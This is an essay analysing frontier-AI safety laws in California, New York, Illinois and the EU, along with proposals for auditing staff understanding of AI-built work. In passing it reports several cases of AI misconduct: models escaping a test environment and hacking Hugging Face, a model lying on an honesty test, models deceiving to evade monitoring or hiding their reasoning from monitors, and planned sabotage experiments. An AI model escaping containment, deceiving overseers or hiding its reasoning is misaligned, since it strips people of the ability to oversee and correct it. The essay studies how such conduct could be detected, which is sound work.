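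Developers may revise their frameworks as freely as they write them. All three state laws require a review at least once a year, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand or make the new version as protective as the old one, and no official has to accept the justification. A developer could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a model crossed it and explain the change a month later. The explanation would have to be honest, since the laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the European Code, signatories have only five business days after confirming an updated framework to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, with a log of what changed and why. Under enforced self-regulation, the old rules would stay in force until the agency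 had approved the new ones.

### What developers must report

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have reason to believe one has occurred. In all three states, developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

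The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the event counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

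The European reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

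### Who checks

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes a system in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify what the developers say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts early and leave people exposed if it waits, so it should begin with a law that produces evidence.

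So far California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 creates no inspectors and requires no audit. The state can read what developers publish, what they report about incidents and internal use, and what employees disclose. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen the means of evaluating developers and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

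Legislators did consider requiring audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require hiring outside evaluators, but later removed the requirement. A similar requirement in the first version of the RAISE Act met fierce opposition and was also removed.

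Illinois kept the independent audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have real authority. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

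The audit would catch a developer that ignored its framework but do little about one that followed a weak framework, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the law and with rules the company wrote. The American oil-spill rules at least required an engineer to certify each company's plan in advance.

Illinois may also have trouble finding auditors. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The careers of the people behind *Trust but Verify* show how small the pool is. Of its thirteen writers, one has since joined the California office that receives developers' reports and another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

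The European Code calls for independent outside evaluators when a company releases a new frontier model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. These evaluators test what the model can do, so they learn little about whether its developer followed its own procedures.

The Code requires signatories to keep their risk staff independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly, which is part of what Braithwaite wanted from a compliance group. The state laws require only that the framework describe "internal governance practices". California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage the risk of incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers there must run an anonymous channel for such reports, send the person who made one a monthly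 update, and show the reports to directors every quarter. An employee who sees managers override the safety team may therefore tell the attorney general, but no one is required to. Braithwaite would have required the compliance director to report it.

### Penalties

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report or makes a misleading statement. New York and Illinois have the same ceiling for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue, so public-interest groups lack the independent enforcement power that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted them to have.

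These sums are small for the companies concerned. If a promised safeguard would delay a model at a cost of $50 million, a $1 million penalty would not persuade a firm that cares only about cost to keep its promise, even if it were certain to be caught. The state would have to rely on lost customers, embarrassment or the threat of a stricter law. A court could also multiply the penalty by finding many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

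Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fine is for breaching the Act, and the Code is only a way of showing compliance, so a signatory that departed from its framework could still argue that it had met its legal duties by other means.

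| Feature | Enforced self-regulation | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled rule-writing | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | The Act compels risk management; signatories agree to write a framework |
| Minimum content | Standards set by the legislature | Ten topics | Ten topics, "in detail" | Ten topics | Topics, plus some standards for risk tiers, security and testing |
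| Approval | Agency ratifies the rules | None | None, though the office may require a copy | None | None for signatories; the Commission assesses other companies' alternatives |
| Public comment | Before ratification | None | None | None | On the Code, but not on each company's framework |
| Independent compliance group | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the auditor assesses internal controls | Signatories keep risk staff independent |
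| Duty to report overruling | Yes, on pain of prosecution | No; employees may report and have protection | No | No; employees may report and have protection | No; signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Audit | Agency inspects the compliance group and makes spot checks | None required | None required | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators test models |
| Sanction | Prosecution for breaking ratified rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

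### Which model the laws resemble

The American laws are closest to management-based regulation because they leave both the goals and the methods largely to the firm. SB 53 defines a catastrophe in terms of deaths and dollar losses, but it doesn't specify how unlikely a developer must make one.

Making a developer liable for departing from its own framework, even if nobody is harmed, does come from enforced self-regulation, or at least from its near relatives. Chrysler was liable in the same way, but the government had certified its cars on the basis of the specifications it later ignored. California's attorney general will enforce frameworks that no public official has judged to be strict enough. American mining law also threatened individual executives with prison, which the state AI laws do not.

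Illinois adds an outside check on compliance and New York adds an office that could become more demanding, but neither changes who decides what is adequate. The EU differs more, because its Code sets some minimum standards and companies that reject it must satisfy the Commission. All four regimes count as meta-regulation in the broad sense.

### The enforcement record

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, and most of the accusations under it have come from one nonprofit, the Midas Project. The group campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, so it reads their promises as an adversary would. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case.

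In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project thought this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. No official body existed to settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

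Google faced a similar complaint that month. It had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increased performance, and its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think users had already been working with a new model. The group also accuses xAI of releasing a model in August 2025 that lied 71.9 percent of the time on an honesty test, above the 50 percent limit in xAI's framework. SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

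The most specific allegation is against OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. It promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, that document has no assessment for loss of control.

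OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and outsiders cannot tell. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results, no later than the model's release, so failing to publish them could itself be a violation. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a precise promise. Anyone could search the documentation for four numbers and find them missing, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex stalled over the meaning of a sentence. A company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse, and companies decide how much to promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini.

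Developers can also choose which of their promises become binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, setting risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. However, SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might find that the voluntary policy is one too. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document.

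In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. The models then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called the gap a mistake. The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap, since an escaped model that injures nobody will often fall outside it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

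Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena demands information and does not mean that the state has found a violation. It does show that California can get answers from a developer without a dedicated inspectorate, at least after something has publicly gone wrong.

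The European Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to build an enforcement record.

### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace much of this. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for overriding state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that they proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that officials had briefly considered a compulsory review. Federal evaluators can test the models they receive, but the scheme sets no standard that developers must meet.

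The proposals of autumn 2026 disagree about who should judge. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would thus make the final decision, and the government would bear the burden of proof. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

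The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would leave developers much less to decide. Under the bill, Congress itself would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Neither proposal has become law.

### Whether any law requires human understanding

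None of these laws requires a developer to set or meet a target for how well its staff understand AI-built work. The state laws use the phrase "meaningful human oversight" only in defining catastrophic risk, which includes crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without it. The phrase places no duty on the engineers who approve a model's code.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand the AI systems they oversee, but only if those systems are "high-risk", such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for signs of malfunction, avoid automatically trusting its output, and override or stop it. This applies to someone in a personnel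 department who reviews an AI system's rankings of applicants, but not to a researcher at a frontier developer who approves an AI agent's changes to a training run, because Article 14 covers the use of a finished high-risk system and not the research that produces a model. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models contain no equivalent requirement.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act comes closer to covering developers' own staff. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that the people who operate those systems for them have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It doesn't specify what level is sufficient or require a test, and someone could know a lot about AI in general without knowing what an AI agent changed the night before.

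The state laws allow a developer to set a target for human understanding in its framework. It could write, under internal governance or the risks of internal use, that a named member of staff must be able to explain every change to a training run without AI help. California would be able to enforce that promise at once, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check whether the company had kept it. The developer could also delete the promise and publish its reasons within 30 days. A company that says nothing about understanding faces no penalty or audit on the subject, which gives it a reason to leave the subject out.

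## What a target for human understanding could measure

Setting any target for human understanding requires deciding what counts as understanding (the definition), how much is enough (the level), who tests it and how (the measurement), and what happens when staff fall short (the consequence). A law telling developers to set their own targets could leave them one of these choices or all four.

Suppose a legislature defined understanding as being able to explain a change to a training run without AI help, and let each developer choose only the share of changes its staff must be able to explain. The law would require outside examiners to test this on a random sample of changes, and would bar a developer that missed its target from releasing the model. If one developer chose 60 percent and another 90, anyone could see that the second target was stricter, because both would measure the same thing.

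If the law let developers decide everything about the target, a developer could define understanding as a person having approved the change, promise this for 95 percent of changes, count the approvals from its own logs, and commit to "review its processes" if the figure dropped. Staff could meet this target by clicking a button, even though 95 percent looks much stricter than 60. The percentage means little until someone has settled how to define and measure understanding, and most of the useful research so far is on those two questions.

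### What company records can show

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding plus informed control. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if staff know as much as before, because agents make more errors, produce more work to check, or speed up progress so that each decision matters more. It can also widen if a company employs people who could follow an experiment but never asks them to.

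A level of understanding that was adequate one year could therefore be too low the next. Chan and colleagues look at whether the need for oversight is rising or falling. They don't say what the right level of understanding is, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for oversight.

They propose fourteen metrics, none of which measures understanding directly. Three come fairly close. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or release a model. For each decision, the researchers involved would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight anyone exercised. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.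 The survey also can't distinguish researchers who thought a recommendation through before accepting it from those who didn't.

Researchers' time is easier to record objectively. Software would classify what is on their screens and report how much of the week they spend writing code, directing agents or reviewing what agents produce. This would show whether review is disappearing, but not how hard anyone was thinking, and it would miss a problem someone worked out on a walk. It could also mislead, because a person who knows a system well may take ten minutes to check a change that would take a newcomer an hour.

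The most informative of the three, and the most laborious, is an "oversight effectiveness retrospective". The company takes a random sample of AI-produced code changes, data analyses and training-run logs, and records what kind of human review each one had. It then tracks which turned out to have defects, how serious they were and how long they took to surface. If reviewers kept missing serious defects, the company would have good evidence that its oversight was failing. A low defect rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the staff understand the work, that the AI is good at it, or that nobody has found the defects yet. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a defect, and on whether a quick glance counts as review.

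Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metrics together. An increase in both AI involvement in big decisions and defects would be worrying in a way that neither increase would be alone. Bodkin and colleagues object that a company could not determine when to stop from any value of these metrics. The objection is fair, but Chan and colleagues set out to collect evidence for people making such decisions. That evidence would be useful to a regulator that has no figures.

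### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI, for their oversight to be meaningful. They argue that below this threshold, oversight becomes an empty procedure in which the person can still approve things without being able to tell whether they should.

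The threshold has three parts. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an AI's output, rather than judging whether it sounds right. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind the work when something goes wrong, under time pressure and without an AI summary. Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or a task has become too risky, and stopping. Lin and colleagues say that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. If so, an average score would be a poor target, because a skilled debugger who never stops a doubtful experiment could still pass.

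For software, they expect engineers to know what the code assumes, which conditions must always hold, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way, but not to remember syntax. An examiner could plant a bug and ask them to diagnose it, or ask them to trace the cause of a past incident, both without AI assistance. If a team can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI, that is one sign it has fallen below the threshold. An advantage of the planted bug over an interview is that the examiner knows the right answer.

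Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly. AI assistance normally hides what people have forgotten. Tests pass and dashboards look normal, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens and someone has to work out why. This would make a slowly declining target dangerous, because there would be little warning before it fell too far.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a threshold exists. Understanding might decline steadily and the loss seem sudden only because nobody tested for it until there was an emergency. Lin and colleagues do not measure a threshold for any job, and they say the concept is "not a regulatory proposal".

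There is better evidence that using AI can reduce understanding in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. But these developers were learning something new, and experts checking a system they built themselves might lose less understanding.

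A definition also has to say whose understanding counts. In *cognitive debt revisited*, software engineering researcher Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the growing gap between how a system is built and a team's shared understanding of how it works, why, and how to change it. The distinction between individual and shared understanding matters because five engineers might each understand a fifth of a system perfectly without any of them knowing what happens when the parts interact.

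### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit is the most detailed proposal for testing understanding. It tests a team, and its unit is a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or its beliefs, such as a new training dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

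The standard is highest for the design, the software and the process. Contributors should be able to explain edge cases and failures, say how the finished software differs from what they asked for, and defend the way they tested it. For findings and analysis, they need to know only how they derived the results and what anomalies appeared. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does.

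The auditors are technical experts who stay with the company for months and can see its code, experiments and plans. They have a fixed budget of audits and choose contributions that look important, novel or poorly reviewed, plus some at random so that trends over time are meaningful. They prepare without telling the team. They can drop an audit and write a short screening report instead if the records already show that people engaged with the work or if the risk is low, unless the contribution was picked at random.

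The auditors give the team too little notice of the meeting for anyone to cram. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can insist on others who played a material part. The contributors spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what they built, why, and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after making the contribution, because the meeting is meant to establish whether they understood it at the time.

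Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional cases, drafted with an AI model. In the first, a team has built a system that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team lead describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the system excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an aborted run could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every code change and all the automated tests had passed.

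In the second case, an engineer reran a benchmark after a strange result and reported only the second run. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run and never entered the problem in the bug tracker, but knows exactly what happened and what remains unexplained. The case passes the audit, with recommendations. A comprehension audit tests only whether people know what they have done, not whether their scientific judgment was good, so a company could pass all its audits and still do careless research.

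The three grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. To pass, each question about design, software and process must have at least one contributor who can answer it, and someone must show that they have properly considered the findings. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. For an important system, about two months is a reasonable deadline for recovering a departed expert's knowledge. A single critical gap, or a pattern of smaller gaps in an important area, results in a fail.

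After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. A contribution that the auditors cannot assess in time faces the same restrictions as one that failed, so avoiding the meeting doesn't help.

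Contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that contributors can't use an appeal to gain extra time to study. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline for a poor result. Bodkin and colleagues hope this will make people candid, and it also avoids blaming one engineer for a workload that management set.

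A developer could still influence much of this. Bodkin and colleagues want the company's safety framework to specify the thresholds, the deadlines and which failures are severe enough to escalate. The grading rubrics also use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which leave room for judgment by whoever applies them.

No frontier laboratory has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22, in which two full-time auditors would work for about three months and the company would not have to act on poor results. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the work of setting up access. They want auditors grading separately to agree at least 90 percent of the time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood everything or the audit was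 bad at finding ignorance. One way to tell would be to audit some people on work they had no part in, because if they also passed, the audit would be failing to detect ignorance.

### How many audits are enough

The number of audits depends on how widespread a problem they are supposed to catch. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance of catching at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the chance we want, *p*, and solving for *n* gives:

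*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and we want a 99 percent chance of catching at least one, *n* is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or just over 16, so we need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the first three rows below, and the same formula gives the fourth.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
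|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would be manageable and would detect a general collapse in understanding, but they would be much less reliable for detecting a moderate loss. If one contribution in ten would fail, all seventeen audits would still pass about one time in six. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25 percent would require 35 audits instead of 17.

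Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare but dangerous gap, such as one team that no longer understands the software that monitors the company's agents. This is why Bodkin and colleagues also let auditors follow signs of risk. Whoever sets the number of audits also decides, in effect, how far understanding can decline before anyone is likely to notice.

### Code review as a warning sign

Auditors could decide where to look using proxy metrics, which are easy to record and might correlate with understanding. Bodkin and colleagues suggest five kinds. Four would come mostly from logs of people's interactions with agents: how specific their instructions are, how much they probe the agent's work, how long they spend inspecting it, and how accurate the documentation is. The fifth is code review, which could be studied in public.

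Their study of open-source projects found far fewer review comments per line of code than in early 2024. It covered 2,135 code repositories and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They counted only what happened within eight weeks of a change's submission, so that recent changes could be compared fairly with older ones. To find AI-written changes, they looked for traces such as the signatures that coding tools leave. These appeared in 17 percent of changes by the second quarter of 2026, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. By then, the median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code than in early 2024.

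People reviewed changes with signs of AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes, so it may come from a few very busy projects. The study also identified 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only a fifth in June 2026, although the share stayed around two-fifths in projects that were active throughout.

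The headline figure also depends on the unit. For changes with no detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell by 54 percent. The study's monthly counts imply that comments per reviewed change fell by only about 24 percent, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1, while the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from changes getting longer. The line counts also include software-generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip. In June 2026, changes with and without signs of AI use both received about 1.1 comments each.

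A reviewer who leaves slightly fewer comments on a much longer change is probably still paying less attention to each line, so the study gives some reason for concern. But a developer that used one of these figures as its measure of understanding could truthfully choose to report a fall of either 54 percent or 24 percent. Bodkin and colleagues treat the metrics only as a guide to where auditors should look. They say that neither stable nor worsening figures prove whether understanding is good or bad.

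### Targets about the inside of a model

A legislature might want staff to understand both the model and the process that produced it. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, spent years trying to explain them fully by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of specific incidents. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

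If these teams no longer treat a full explanation as their main goal, a law that made one a condition of release would either amount to a ban on frontier models or, more likely, lead companies to weaken the meaning of "explain" until they could comply. The EU AI Act already has a requirement that companies could weaken in this way. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that Article 14 calls for people overseeing high-risk systems to "correctly interpret" the output, but sets no standard of accuracy or method of checking. A coloured map of which inputs the system responded to could technically satisfy the requirement, even if it revealed little about why the system gave its answer.

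Cammarata is more optimistic about the science. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. For years, many researchers believed that networks pack such concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons almost impossible to interpret. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In image models with a better architecture, Cammarata found that at least 99 percent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata believes most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable, but calls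 this a working hypothesis.

The same report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Someone might know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to predict what billions of them will do together. A legislature would be unwise to set a required level of understanding while experts disagree this much.

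Narrower targets are more realistic. Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. An auditor could check a promise to reach those rates, but would need the developer to grant access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators usually lack. False alarms might also be a problem, because a 1 percent rate would produce ten million of them across the billion or so agent actions that Anthropic has reported screening. And a working probe is a safeguard, which staff could install without understanding why the model deceives anyone.

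A developer might also propose to count how much of its agents' written reasoning people read. That would be easy to measure, but it is becoming less informative, because staff could read all of the reasoning and still miss more of what matters than they would have with earlier models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

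### Whether people need to understand the work at all

All these proposals assume that human understanding is worth protecting, but there is a serious case that AI review could replace it. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems may eventually make fewer errors than people, and that automated tools may check their work better or more cheaply. Agents can also work under constant surveillance, which human employees would not accept. The oversight gap could then shrink while human understanding declined. In that case, a law that made experts spend their days studying code would protect the weaker of the two checks and take time from safety research.

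Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that it cannot replace human understanding until someone does. People also have to build and understand the software that controls and reviews AI agents. If AI also writes that software and nobody studies it, the company is relying on one piece of unexamined work to check another. Bodkin and colleagues would drop the requirement if a developer could produce a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

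This argument is about who has the burden of proof. It seems right to place it on the developer, given what could go wrong, but nobody has shown that human review is adequate either, and the bugs that Anthropic's engineers missed are evidence that it isn't.

Lin and colleagues add that people would lose their understanding even if the AI were always correct. In that case, the loss would not harm safety. Their point is stronger for an AI that is very rarely wrong, because the people who have to step in when it errs would be badly out of practice.

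I think the possibility of deception is a better reason to keep people involved. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one without it. An AI reviewer could therefore do well in every test and still let certain kinds of sabotage through. People who understand the work are a separate check, with different weaknesses. How much they add depends on whether they would notice sabotage, but comprehension audits test only whether they can explain their own work.

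Experiments could settle some of this. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. A company could run the test with AI review alone, then add reviewers who had studied the work and run it again. The result would not be conclusive, because a model following instructions may behave differently from one with its own reasons to deceive. But if the added reviewers caught no additional sabotage, it would be hard to justify making a developer pay people to understand the work.

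The company could make the same comparison using retrospectives on ordinary defects, as long as it assigned changes to human or AI review at random. Otherwise, human reviewers would tend to get the riskier changes, which would make their record look worse than it should. Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai does not provide this comparison because it included only bugs that had got past the engineers, so it excluded any that the engineers had caught and the AI would have missed.

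## The case that self-set targets would strengthen oversight

The simplest argument for making developers set targets is that outsiders can check a written target. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. Similarly, a developer that had to state who can explain which systems would be making a claim that outsiders could test.

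Even a weak target would let outsiders see how much a developer is willing to leave unexplained. If a developer promises that its staff can explain half of the changes to its training runs, customers, journalists and legislators can ask why it accepts that nobody may understand the other half.

The company's own leaders would also learn from self-set targets. Braithwaite recalled that Allied Chemical polluted the James River with a pesticide called Kepone. The product earned Allied $600,000 a year, and the pollution cost it almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and efforts to make amends. Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have fixed the problem if an internal compliance group had told top management and threatened to go to the government. The head of an AI developer could be just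 as unaware that nobody on the staff has studied the software that monitors the company's agents, and a duty to set and test a target would make someone find out.

Self-set targets could also settle who is responsible. Braithwaite found that drug companies kept some records that showed internally who was to blame for a failure and others that hid this from outsiders. He concluded that a company can usually assign responsibility clearly when it wants to. A target that names the person who must be able to explain each system would oblige a developer to make that assignment. The need is greater with AI agents, because a change that one agent wrote and another reviewed may have no obvious human owner.

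### What insiders can see

Developers also know their own work better than any agency does, and they can inspect more of it. Braithwaite reported that in 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body that policed its members under federal law, inspected 45 percent of them. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. He also described an Australian factory owned by an American drug company. Three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, which adds up to at least thirty inspector-days a year. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about the visit in advance.

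The company's inspectors also learned more per visit than the government's. Many had doctorates and knew the firm's products. An American executive told Braithwaite that employees had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, whereas the company's compliance staff "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer".

A company's own inspectors could also set traps. One quality assurance manager suspected that laboratory staff who got a low reading for a drug's strength would assume the test was wrong and write down 100 percent, so the manager periodically slipped weak samples into the batch to see whether anyone noticed. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. The planted bug that Lin and colleagues suggest for testing programmers works the same way, and a developer could try it on its own staff at any time. An outside examiner would need permission to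 insert the bug and enough knowledge of the code to make it convincing.

The securities figures are more than fifty years old and the drug-factory figures more than forty, and both are weaker evidence than they seem. The securities comparison uses different years and different dealers, and it counts inspections but not the violations they found. The drug comparison describes a single factory, in an industry where only some of the more reputable firms had such teams. More importantly, the securities association was checking whether its members obeyed the SEC's regulations. The figures therefore support letting an industry do much of the inspecting, but they are not evidence for letting it choose the standard.

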